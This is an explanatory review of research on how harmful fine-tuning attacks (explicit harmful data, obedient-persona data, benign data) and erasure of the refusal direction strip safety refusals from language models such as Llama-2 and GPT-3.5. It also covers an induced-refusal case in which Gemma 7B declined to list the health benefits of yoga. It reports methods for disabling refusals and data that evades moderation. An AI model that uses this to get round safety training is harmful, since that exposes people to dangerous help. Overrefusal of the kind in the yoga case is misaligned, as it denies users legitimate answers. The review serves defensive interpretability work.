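# Do different harmful fine-tuning attacks break a language model's safety through different internal routes?

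## Three ways fine-tuning removes refusals, and how an internal route is measured

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it on a large body of text, then train it further to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. An *aligned model* is one that has had this safety training and has not been attacked since. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit the model to a company's task or house style. It changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model processes text, and can undo the safety training.

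Three kinds of fine-tuning data can make a model answer requests it used to refuse. An *explicit harmful attack* trains the model on harmful requests paired with answers that fulfill them. An *identity-shifting attack* uses harmless examples in which the model takes on an unconditionally obedient persona. *Benign fine-tuning* uses ordinary harmless data, and may weaken refusals without anyone intending it. Although the outcome is the same, the changes inside the model may differ. An attack's *internal route* is the change inside the model through which it removes refusals. The route matters for defense because a safeguard built around one internal change may do nothing against another.

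### The three attacks side by side

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first compared the three kinds of data in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They used two models that were standard at the time: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could fine-tune only by uploading data to the company's service, and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone can download. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 categories that the two companies' usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the harmfulness of every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full harmful help). The table shows the share of answers that scored 5, which Qi and colleagues call the harmfulness rate.

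| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before → after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 explicitly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples (highest result) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
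| LLaVA-Instruct (images and text) | not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning on ten identity-shifting examples, none of them harmful, raised the rate of harmful responses by up to 87.3 percentage points in GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1 points in Llama-2, nearly as much as fine-tuning on a hundred openly harmful examples. The comparison is uneven, though, because the identity-shifting tests included the persona's standing instruction with each harmful request and addressed the model by the persona's name. The same instruction did not break the aligned models, so fine-tuning clearly had an effect, but the 87.3-point increase was measured with the persona cued and doesn't show how the model behaves without that cue.

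Benign data did much less damage. In both models and across the benign datasets, safety degraded more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories. Qi and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the damage. One is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what earlier training put in place. The other is a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness, so that training a model to be helpful makes it less harmless. Both are guesses about internal routes, and Qi and colleagues could not distinguish between them because they examined only the models' outputs.

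The datasets also differ greatly in how easily moderation tools detect them. GPT-4 flagged all 100 of the explicitly harmful examples, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 17% of the instructions and 21% of the answers. Neither flagged any of the identity-shifting examples. The attacks therefore use visibly different data but produce similar behavior, and the open question is whether they change the model internally in the same way.

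Fine-tuning also reduces refusals in models newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2. *Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, January 2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on all three kinds of data. The model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests it answered instead of refusing, rose from 1.5% to 95.5% after explicit harmful examples, to 84.5% after identity-shifting ones, and to between 7.6% and 30.9% after harmless datasets. GPT-4.1's rate rose from 0 to 12.4% after fine-tuning on a harmless database-query task through OpenAI's service. The tests included no model newer than GPT-4.1, so they do not show how well the newest models and the fine-tuning services of late 2026 resist these attacks.

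### From request to refusal

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Leaving out some details, such as normalization, one layer does this:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big)$$

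Here $x_i^{(l)}$ is the vector at token position $i$ as it enters layer $l$. Attention adds information from positions 1 to $i$ to this vector, and the MLP, a small feed-forward network, adds a result computed from position $i$ alone. Each position therefore carries a running total through the layers, called the *residual stream*, and its values at any point are the model's activations. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks the next token from those scores.

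For a model to refuse a harmful request, its early and middle layers must build up the information that the request is harmful, attention must carry that information to the end of the prompt, and later layers must use it to give high scores to words that begin a refusal. Fine-tuning could disrupt any of these steps, or leave them intact and add a competing tendency to comply.

The first token of the response is a convenient place to see the result. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* is a September 2026 study of models that take speech as input. In *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026), all 300 recorded refusals by the model Qwen2.5-Omni open with "I'm", and none of 180 compliant answers begins with "I". One can therefore collect the usual refusal openers in a set $R$ and the usual compliance openers in a set $C$,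 and compute a margin from the logits $z$ of the first token:

$$G = \log\sum_{t\in R} e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t\in C} e^{z_t}$$

A higher $G$ means a stronger tendency to refuse. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) uses a similar measure for text models, the difference between the probabilities of refusal tokens and all other tokens. Experimenters can also place a *refusal prefix*, the first words of a refusal, at the start of the answer and observe whether the model continues refusing.

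The first-token shortcut fails when the rest of an answer doesn't match its opening. Zhang and colleagues tested a variant of harmful fine-tuning that makes models begin with a refusal and then answer anyway, and it reached an attack success rate of 96.4% on Llama-3.1. A first-token measure would count many of these answers as safe. Fewer refusal phrases also don't necessarily mean more harmful help. When *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) removed one component of refusal from a late layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT, formal refusals of harmful prompts fell from 100% to 75%, but 15 of those 25 percentage points went to softer deflections, in which the model changes the subject without saying "I cannot".

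### The refusal direction

Much of the work on internal routes leans on a result from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They ran aligned models on harmful and harmless instructions, recorded the activations at the tokens that close the user's turn, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p\in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p\in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(p)$$

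With 128 training prompts of each kind, this gives one candidate vector for every layer and every closing token. Arditi and colleagues kept the candidate that worked best on held-out prompts and called it the *refusal direction*, $r$. To induce refusal they added $r$ to the residual stream at the layer it came from. To prevent refusal they erased whatever part of each activation lies along it, at every layer and position:

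$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top}x), \qquad \hat{r} = r/\lVert r\rVert$$

Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic, though real models have thousands. Suppose harmful prompts average $(4, 5)$ and harmless ones $(1, 1)$. Then $r = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8)$. A harmful prompt with activation $(5, 5)$ has a component of $0.6\cdot5 + 0.8\cdot5 = 7$ along the refusal direction. Erasing it leaves $(5, 5) - 7\cdot(0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$, whose component along $\hat{r}$ is zero. Adding $r$ to a harmless prompt's activation of $(2, 1)$ gives $(5, 5)$, so later layers receive the same activation as they would for the harmful prompt.

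Arditi and colleagues erased and added the refusal direction in 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Erasing it made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. The effect of erasure varied by model and system prompt (the standing instruction that comes before the user's text). After they built the erasure into the weights, Qwen 7B answered 79.2% of a standard set of harmful requests. Llama-2 7B answered 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it.

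Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* that one direction is not enough to describe refusal. They searched for directions by gradient descent instead of averaging activations, optimizing each one so that adding it would cause refusal and erasing it would remove refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. In the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, they found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction has these effects.

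They also found that erasing one direction in early layers can weaken another in later layers, even when the two are at right angles. So they counted two directions as independent only if erasing either one left the other's expression unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this stricter standard. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together removed refusal better than erasing the averaged direction. Wollschläger and colleagues point out that all of these directions were trained on the same target answers, which may limit how distinct the underlying mechanisms are.

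The results in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) fall between these two views. Across 11 sets of refusal prompts, different types of refusal have different directions, yet erasing one direction drawn from all 11 sets suppresses refusal broadly. Refusal seems to have a large common part with smaller parts around it. Two attacks could therefore weaken different directions in the cone and still look alike when only the common part is measured. An attack could also leave the averaged direction fairly intact and remove refusals by changing something else.

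### Recognizing harm is separate from refusing

The averaging recipe is ambiguous because the harmful prompts are also the ones that an aligned model refuses. The difference between the two averages could therefore represent the prompt's harmfulness, the model's decision to refuse, or a mix of both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by using harmful instructions that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

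They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. At the end of the instruction, the activations grouped by harmfulness, with accepted harmful requests close to refused harmful ones. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse, with accepted harmful requests close to accepted harmless ones. Removing the closing markers also made models refuse far less, which suggests that the decision to refuse often forms at those markers.

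Grouping alone is weak evidence. A model might accept a harmful request because it has misjudged the request as harmless by the end of the prompt. In that case both positions would encode harmfulness, and the later one would encode it wrongly. Zhao and colleagues raise this objection in a LessWrong forum post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, and answer it with an intervention. They took a harmlessness-versus-harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction and a refusal direction from the end of the prompt. They then appended a question to each instruction, asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. For a request to bake a cake, the models answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction flipped the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". According to slides by Zhao and colleagues,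 the two directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama-2, where 1 would mean identical and 0 unrelated.

A commenter on the post objected that answering "No" to a question is hardly the same as declining to help. Zhao and colleagues largely agreed. They said the refusal direction pushes the model toward words that express refusal, and that it is still unclear whether models also encode a higher-level decision to decline. This casts more doubt on the name "refusal direction" than on the separation between the two directions, because only the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgment of harm.

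According to the abstract of Zhao and colleagues' paper, fine-tuning a model until it complies with harmful requests has "minimal impact" on its "internal belief of harmfulness", where "belief" means how close the activation lies to the harmful group or the harmless one. Their project page extends this claim to beliefs about refusal. The extension is hard to reconcile with their own grouping result, because if the activation at the end of the prompt tracks what the model is about to do, it should change when the model learns to comply. The claim about harmfulness is therefore safer to rely on. It covers only training to accept harmful instructions, so we can't infer from it how training on an obedient persona or a harmless dataset affects the same signal.

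*LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* offers a conjecture about why fine-tuning on a few examples can weaken refusals across many topics. Harmfulness directions vary across risk categories, while refusal directions are more uniform. If fine-tuning acts on the shared refusal signal, training on a handful of topics would affect refusals on all of them. This fits the ten-example results of Qi and colleagues, although nobody had tested it on those models.

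### What the measuring tools can show

A *probe* is a simple classifier, often a weighted sum of the activation's entries, trained to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. If it succeeds on new prompts, the activations at that layer and position contain information that distinguishes the two, which we call "harm recognition" below. Success does not show that the model uses this information. A probe can also succeed by detecting something other than harm, such as vocabulary that the harmful prompts share.

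Researchers usually grade a probe by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, eight of the nine possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 0.89. If fine-tuning then lowers all six scores by 0.5, the AUROC stays the same, but a threshold of 0.5 that caught two of the harmful prompts before now catches none. A probe can therefore have a high AUROC after an attack even if the signal is too weak to trigger the parts of the model that used to respond to it. The result also depends on whether the experimenter reuses the aligned model's probe or trains a new one on the attacked model. A new probe can find information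 that has moved to a different direction, where the model's original mechanisms may no longer detect it.

The *logit lens* applies the model's final readout to a middle layer's activation, as if processing stopped there, and lists the most likely next words. Applied at each layer, it shows how "Sorry" rises in the ranking in an aligned model and where that rise stalls in an attacked one. The readout matches the format of the last layer, so an uninformative result in an early layer may mean only that the information is there in another format. The lens also only observes activations, so it can't establish that layer 15 contributed to a word that appears there, since earlier layers may have produced it.

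*Activation patching* does intervene. The experimenter runs the aligned model and the attacked model on the same harmful prompt, copies the activation at one layer and position from the aligned run into the attacked one, and lets the attacked model finish. One can express the effect as the share of the lost refusal margin that comes back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{G_{\text{patched}} - G_{\text{attacked}}}{G_{\text{aligned}} - G_{\text{attacked}}}$$

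If the aligned margin is 6, the attacked one −4 and the patched one 1, the patch has recovered half of the lost margin. This is causal evidence that the copied activation contains something the attack removed. However, copying the whole residual stream at the last position of the last layer always recovers the full margin, because that vector alone determines the first token, so the result does not show where the damage began. Patching single components avoids this problem but can miss damage that another component compensates for.

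A method related to patching transplants weights instead of activations. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026) transplanted parts of safety-trained models into matched models without that training. In one pair, on 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, transplanting all MLP weights restored 27 refusals and transplanting all attention weights restored 10. When MLP blocks were added one group at a time, layers 8 to 11 ranked first in all six searches. In five of the six, however, adding further blocks from the safety-trained model reduced refusals at some point. Components interact, so their separate effects do not add up to the total effect. The experiment also shows where safety training stored refusal, but an attack may act on other parts of the model.

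### Four tests of a different route

These tools can test the claim that the attacks take different routes, but it consists of four separate claims, and some could be true while others are false.

One test of harm recognition is whether a probe can still separate harmful from harmless prompts after an attack. If it can after one attack but not after another, the attacks differ fundamentally, because the first model still represents harm but complies anyway, while the second has lost the distinction. If the probe works after both, the result is less informative, since everything downstream of recognition could still differ.

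A more thorough test identifies which layers and components change the output. Patching and the logit lens are tests of this kind, and the first direct comparison of two attacks, made in Llama-2, also used this approach. A difference between attacks is stronger evidence of separate routes when the attacks are equally strong. If one model answers 95% of harmful requests and the other 20%, the weaker attack may have caused the same internal change to a lesser degree.

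Another test is whether the same repair works on both models. The repair might add the refusal direction back, restore some of the original weights, or retrain on refusals. Success on both suggests a shared route, but the strength of that evidence depends on how specific the repair is. Restoring all the original weights would undo any attack, so it can't distinguish between routes, and retraining may teach the model a new way to refuse without reversing the damage. Unequal success can also mislead. When Qi and colleagues mixed refusal examples into the fine-tuning data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the harmfulness rate fell from 91.8% to 23.0% for explicit harmful data and from 87.3% to 13.0% for identity-shifting data, but only from 31.8% to 22.1% for Alpaca. The first two mixtures had one refusal for every attack example, while Alpaca is far larger than the thousand refusals added to it. The weaker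 effect on Alpaca may therefore reflect the smaller proportion of refusals as much as a difference in route.

The remaining test compares the weight updates, the differences between the weights after and before fine-tuning. The simplest measure is the cosine similarity between two updates. Another compares the subspaces that contain their main directions. If $U$ and $V$ hold those directions as orthonormal columns, the overlap is

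$$\phi = \frac{\lVert U^{\top}V\rVert_F^2}{\min(\operatorname{rank} U,\ \operatorname{rank} V)}$$

which is 0 when the subspaces are at right angles and 1 when one contains the other. Zhang and colleagues used it on training gradients, the weight changes that an example calls for, and found overlaps of 0.75 to 0.94 between a single refusal example and the average over a large set of refusals. So different refusals pull the weights in much the same directions. The measure ignores sign, however: an update and its exact reverse score 1, and a high overlap between two attacks would need a cosine beside it. Most of an update may also concern style or subject matter, which can make two attacks look unrelated even when the small part that disables refusal is the same. The training method matters too. LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning, trains small low-rank additions and leaves the original weights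 fixed, so a LoRA update and a full one can differ in shape whatever the data.

A toy model shows how two attacks can give the same results on some of these tests and different results on others. Let the refusal margin be $G = a h - c$, where $h$ is the harm signal (1 for a harmful request, 0 for a harmless one), $a$ is how strongly that signal drives refusal, and $c$ is a general tendency to comply. The model refuses when $G$ is positive. With $a = 8$ and $c = 3$, the aligned model has a margin of 5 on harmful requests, which it refuses, and −3 on harmless ones, which it answers. One attack weakens the signal's effect on refusal by lowering $a$ to 1. Another raises $c$ to 10 without changing $a$. Both attacked models now have a margin of −2 on harmful requests, so both comply.

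A probe reads $h$ perfectly in both models, so harm recognition does not distinguish them. Restoring the original connection repairs the model with the cut connection but has no effect on the other. The two updates change different weights, so their cosine is 0. A crude repair that adds 5 to every margin makes both models refuse harmful requests again, at a margin of 3, and attack success rate alone would suggest that they had the same fault. On harmless requests, however, the model with the cut connection now has a margin of 2 and refuses, while the compliant model has a margin of −5 and answers normally. A repair test must include harmless requests to detect this difference.

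## Harmful examples against an obedient persona in Llama-2

Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *No Two Devils Alike*, were the first to compare how the explicit harmful attack and the identity-shifting attack work inside a model. They concluded that the two attacks work very differently and require different defenses. Their experiments give fairly good evidence that the explicit attack weakens a signal in the upper layers that the identity-shifting attack leaves in place. This difference is much weaker evidence that the attacks require different defenses.

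### Two equally harmful models

Leong and colleagues used Llama-2-7B-Chat because Meta's extensive safety training had made it reliably refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned one copy on ten explicitly harmful examples and another on the ten identity-shifting examples from Qi and colleagues. GPT-4 then rated each copy's answers to the 330 harmful instructions that Qi and colleagues had used. The average harmfulness score rose from nearly 1 to about 4.5 in both copies, and about three quarters of the answers scored 5. For the internal comparison, Leong and colleagues chose the checkpoints with the most similar scores.

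The earlier results came from prompts that included the persona's standing instruction, so the researchers also tested both models without the system prompts used in fine-tuning. Neither model's harmfulness score changed much, and they left those prompts out of the rest of the analysis. So the persona model (the copy that went through the identity-shifting attack) complies even without its standing instruction, and the internal differences below don't come from having that instruction in the prompt.

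Many of the 330 instructions are several sentences long and mix intentions, which makes activations hard to interpret. Leong and colleagues therefore wrote 110 shorter harmful instructions in the same categories and added an equal number of harmless ones from Alpaca. They wrote another 55 harmful instructions, each paired with a harmless version that differs in as few words as possible. To test on outside data, they used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, and harmless ones from Dolly.

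The study divided a refusal into three stages. In the first, the model recognizes that a request is harmful and turns this information into a signal to refuse. In the second, it opens its answer with words such as "Sorry". In the third, it completes the refusal without adding harmful content. Because the first stage includes both recognition and the signal, an attack that blocked only the signal would count as damage to this stage even if the model still recognized harm.

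### The path to the end of the prompt

To see how the aligned model carries information about harm, Leong and colleagues patched activations between the paired prompts. They ran the model on the harmless twin, replaced the residual stream at one layer and position with its value from the harmful version, and checked how far this brought back "Sorry" as the first word. The recovery formula in the previous section compares two models on one prompt. This test compares two prompts in one model, and its score is

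$$\delta = \frac{z_{\text{patched}}[\text{Sorry}] - z_{\text{harmless}}[\text{Sure}]}{z_{\text{harmful}}[\text{Sorry}] - z_{\text{harmless}}[\text{Sure}]}$$

where $z$ is the logit of the word in brackets and the subscript names the run. Suppose "Sorry" has a logit of 20 on the harmful prompt, and on the harmless one "Sure" has 14 and "Sorry" has 8. A patch that raises "Sorry" to 17 scores $(17-14)/(20-14) = 0.5$. Leong and colleagues describe the score as running from 0 to 1, but with the formula as printed a patch that does nothing would score $(8-14)/6 = -1$ here. This makes the absolute values hard to interpret. It does less harm to the comparison of layers and positions, because within one pair of prompts only the patched logit of "Sorry" varies.

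At about layer 10 of Llama-2-7B-Chat's 32 layers, information from the harmful words reaches the first token of the marker that closes the user's turn. By about layer 14 it has reached the last tokens of the prompt, and later layers turn it into a preference for refusing. The patching gives causal evidence for this route, and because the twin prompts differ only in a few words, differences in length or writing style can't explain the result. But Leong and colleagues patched only the aligned model, so the evidence about what the attacks changed comes from other, mostly observational tests.

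The path seems to be common across aligned models. In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) examined six of them from the Gemma 2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. They patched activations from harmless prompts into harmful ones, either at the instruction or at the closing template, the fixed tokens between the instruction and the answer. Patching the template did much more to make the models comply than patching the instruction. Many attention heads also shifted from the instruction to the template when the request was harmful. These results agree with the finding by Zhao and colleagues that the decision to refuse often forms at the closing markers. They make the last token a sensible place to look for damage, although Leong, Yin and colleagues tested no fine-tuning attacks.

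### The harm signal after each attack

Leong and colleagues next used probes to check whether the harm signal still reached the upper layers. At each layer $l$ of the aligned model, they took activations at the last prompt token from half of the 110 harmful and 110 harmless instructions and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, as Arditi and colleagues did to find the refusal direction. After normalizing the resulting direction, $d^{(l)}$, they used it to score new prompts:

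$$p^{(l)}(x) = \sigma\big(d^{(l)\top} x\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

A score near 1 means the activation resembles those of harmful prompts. They applied these probes, without refitting them, to the aligned model and both attacked models. They measured the probes' performance by AUROC and by F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that the probe flags with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful. Unlike AUROC, F1 depends on the cutoff.

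In the aligned model, the probes separate harmful from harmless prompts well from about layer 14 to the last layer. After the explicit attack, they still work from layer 14 to about layer 19 but do much worse in later layers. After the identity-shifting attack, they perform almost exactly as they do in the aligned model.

In the explicitly attacked model, middle-layer activations still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, and the damage comes afterward. The abstract of *No Two Devils Alike* describes the explicit attack as aggressively targeting the "harmful recognition" stage, which is misleading if recognition just means making that distinction. The finding is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' claim that training a model to accept harmful instructions barely changes its internal judgment of harm.

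The probe may detect a coming refusal more than it detects harm. It uses the method for finding the refusal direction, applied at the last prompt token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by whether the model is about to refuse. This would explain why the probe fails after the explicit attack, since that model no longer refuses.

But the persona model no longer refuses either, and the probe still works on it. Whatever we call the signal, it persists to the top layers of the persona model, which complies anyway, while in the explicitly attacked model it largely disappears before those layers. This is the best evidence in the study for two different routes. In the toy margin $G = ah - c$ from the previous section, the explicit attack resembles a fall in $a$, the strength with which harm drives refusal, and the identity-shifting attack resembles a rise in $c$, the general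 tendency to comply.

The persona result is also slightly at odds with the grouping Zhao and colleagues found, under which accepted harmful requests should lie near accepted harmless ones at the last token. Both findings can hold if harmful requests move toward the accepted group but still score somewhat higher than harmless ones. A test of which group is closer can miss this gap, but a probe measures it.

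Leong and colleagues used only probes fitted on the aligned model, so "largely loses" also needs a qualification. Above layer 19, the signal may have just moved to another direction, where a defender could still find it with a newly trained probe.

Leong and colleagues' probes may also partly detect topic and vocabulary, because of the prompts they used. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* that a classifier using only word frequencies can separate the harmful prompts of AdvBench, a standard test set, from Alpaca's harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.992. Leong and colleagues used a similar contrast. The 55 pairs of near-identical prompts would have been a harder test, but Leong and colleagues used them only for patching. The drop may not be general either, since Lee and colleagues found that probes from an aligned Llama-3.1-8B kept an AUROC of at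 least 0.892 after harmful fine-tuning, including at layers 19 and 24.

### Equal shifts in unknown directions

If the persona model keeps the harm signal, the identity-shifting attack must have changed something else. To look for it, Leong and colleagues ran the same prompts through the attacked and aligned models and measured the average Euclidean distance between their activations at each layer. The explicit attack moved the activations of harmful prompts much further than those of harmless ones. The identity-shifting attack moved both by about the same distance, roughly as far as the explicit attack moved those of harmless prompts.

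Leong and colleagues inferred that the shift caused by the identity-shifting attack is orthogonal (at right angles) to the direction of harmfulness. This doesn't follow, because a distance contains no information about direction. For example, suppose the horizontal axis is the harm direction, with harmful prompts at $(4, 0)$, harmless ones at $(-4, 0)$, and the probe's cutoff at zero. An attack that moves every prompt by $(0, 3)$, orthogonal to the harm direction, and one that moves every prompt by $(-3, 0)$, entirely along it, both produce a distance of 3 for every prompt.

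Even combined with the distances, the probe doesn't settle the question. After the second attack, harmful prompts sit at 1 on the horizontal axis and harmless ones at −7, so the probe still classifies all of them correctly. But the harm signal has fallen from 4 to 1, which might be too weak for later layers to trigger a refusal. The persona model's good probe scores rule out some possibilities, such as a shift that makes the two groups overlap, but they don't rule out a uniform shift toward the harmless side.

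Leong and colleagues could have tested the claim directly by computing the cosine between the average shift $\Delta$ and the probe direction:

$$\cos(\Delta, d) = \frac{\Delta^{\top} d}{\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Even then, a cosine near zero would be weak evidence of anything special about the persona. Llama-2-7B's activations have 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096} \approx 0.016$ in absolute value, so almost any change unrelated to harm would look orthogonal. A long shift with a small cosine can also move activations far along the harm direction, so it would help to compare the size of that component, $\Delta^{\top}d/\lVert d\rVert$, with the original gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

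The training data might also explain why the explicit attack moves activations on harmful prompts further. That attack trains on harmful prompts, while the identity-shifting data contains none. Fine-tuning could change activations most on prompts that resemble the training examples, in which case the selective shift would mainly reflect the data's subject matter.

### The first word of the answer

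Both attacks have to change the model's first word, and at this second stage they have more in common. Leong and colleagues collected the 30 most common candidates for the first token on harmful prompts and measured how each one's average logit changed. They called a token suppressed if its logit fell by more than 1, and boosted if it rose by more than 1. Eight tokens were suppressed by both attacks:

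| First token | Explicit harmful attack | Identity-shifting attack |
|---|---|---|
| I | −14.9 | −6.6 |
| Sorry | −10.3 | −5.1 |
| My | −9.6 | −4.5 |
| As | −7.4 | −4.8 |
| Unfortunately | −7.2 | −2.7 |
| Ap (a word fragment) | −6.2 | −3.4 |
| However | −4.5 | −2.0 |
| Hello | −4.2 | −2.4 |
| Average of these eight | −8.0 | −3.9 |

The explicit attack also suppressed "Thank", "No" and "It", which brings its average over all suppressed tokens to −7.0. Leong and colleagues compare this with −3.9 for the identity-shifting attack. Not all the suppressed tokens express refusal. The most important is "I", because Llama-2-7B-Chat opens with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 harmful instructions (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024, *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*).

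Logits work on an exponential scale. If one token's logit falls by 7.0 and another's stays the same, the first token's odds against the second shrink by a factor of $e^{7.0}$, or about 1,100. A fall of 3.9 shrinks them by a factor of about 49. This comparison leaves out the boosted tokens, which gained 4.1 logits on average after the explicit attack and 3.9 after the identity-shifting one. The average gap between boosted and suppressed tokens therefore changed by 11.1 logits after the explicit attack and by 7.8, about 70% as much, after the identity-shifting one.

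The two attacks boosted different kinds of words. The explicit attack boosted words that open lists and instructions, such as "1" (+12.9 logits) and "Below" (+5.6). The identity-shifting attack boosted "Ful" (+9.1) and "Of" (+8.6), which look like the start of stock phrases of agreement. Both also boosted some of the same words: "Here", "To", "The" and "You". Much of this probably reflects the style of the training answers, and a different set of ten examples might have boosted other words without changing how the attack disables refusal.

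To find which parts of the model caused these changes, Leong and colleagues applied the logit lens to the output of each attention and MLP block instead of to the whole residual stream. In both attacked models, the last layer's MLP contributed most, strongly promoting the boosted words and changing the suppressed ones relatively little. Attention above layer 23 also promoted the boosted words in both models. The attacks differed in their effects on the MLPs before the last layer. After the explicit attack, MLPs in roughly layers 18 to 23 suppressed the refusal words, but after the identity-shifting attack, the MLPs had no significant effect of this kind.

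The probes also begin to fail in layers 18 to 23 after the explicit attack. Leong and colleagues infer that the attack blocks the refusal signal by suppressing what these MLPs contribute to refusal words. This is a plausible account of how a cut connection might look inside a transformer, but it rests on two observations in the same layers, neither of which involves an intervention. A block that lowers "Sorry" according to the logit lens might be responding to damage in earlier layers, or later layers might cancel its effect.

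As the paper defines it, the lens also applies the model's final normalization to each block's output separately before converting it to logits. Normalization discards length, so outputs of $(1, 2)$ and $(10, 20)$ get the same reading even though the second adds ten times as much to the residual stream. The readings therefore show which words each block favors, but they do not add up to the change in the final logits, so the claim that the last MLP contributes most deserves some caution.

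It's also unclear where the persona model's fall of 3.9 logits comes from if its MLPs barely affect the refusal words. Attention may account for it. The final normalization could also be responsible, because a large addition in favor of agreeable openings makes the whole vector longer, and normalizing a longer vector shrinks every other contribution. In that case, the identity-shifting attack would lower the refusal words' logits only by promoting agreeable openings.

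### Continuing a refusal that has already begun

The third stage tests what an attacked model does after its answer has begun with a refusal. Leong and colleagues had the aligned model write five refusals for each harmful instruction in the held-out half of their 110, cut these to different lengths, and placed them at the start of the attacked models' answers. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify unsafe text, judged how each answer continued. They reported

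$$\text{normalized unsafe rate} = \frac{\text{unsafe answers with the refusal prefix}}{\text{unsafe answers without it}}$$

so that 0 means the prefix eliminated unsafe answers and 1 means it made no difference. If a model gives 80 unsafe answers normally and 40 with the prefix, the rate is 0.5.

The rate stayed at around one half even with a 50-token prefix, which is long enough for a couple of full sentences declining the request. Longer prefixes should make refusal easier, because they leave less doubt about where the answer is going. The persona model generally did worse than the explicitly attacked one and often returned to harmful content regardless of the prefix. Adding Llama-2's default safety instruction to the prompt helped both models only a little.

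A comparison with a model that never had safety training suggests that fine-tuning did more than erase that training from the chat models. Erasure alone could explain some loss at this stage. Qi and colleagues (2024) started the base Llama-2-7B model's answers with short refusal prefixes, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the prefix. That is 3% to 24% of the original rate, well below the half that remained in the attacked chat models, even though the base model's prefixes were only a few words long.

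The two studies used different prompts and different judges, so the size of the gap means little, but its direction is informative. Even without safety training, a language model learns from ordinary text that "I apologize, but I cannot" usually leads to a refusal. The attacked models often failed to follow this pattern, which suggests that fine-tuning gave them an active tendency to comply as well as removing a safeguard.

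The persona model's worse result fits this reading. If the explicit attack works partly by preventing the signal to refuse from reaching the first word, supplying that word should restore some of the model's safety. A persona that complies with everything could keep affecting each later word. This remains a guess, because Leong and colleagues didn't trace activations during these longer answers. The opening words could also matter because one set of training answers made it more natural than the other did to return to the task after an odd beginning.

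### A difference in kind or in amount

Matching the two models on harmfulness score removes the most obvious confound, but a score of 4.5 is close to the maximum of 5. Once a model answers nearly every harmful request, further training can suppress refusal words more without changing the score. The explicit attack suppressed the eight shared words about twice as strongly, so it may have pushed its model further past the point where refusal stops. If so, some of the apparent difference in route is a difference in strength that the score doesn't measure.

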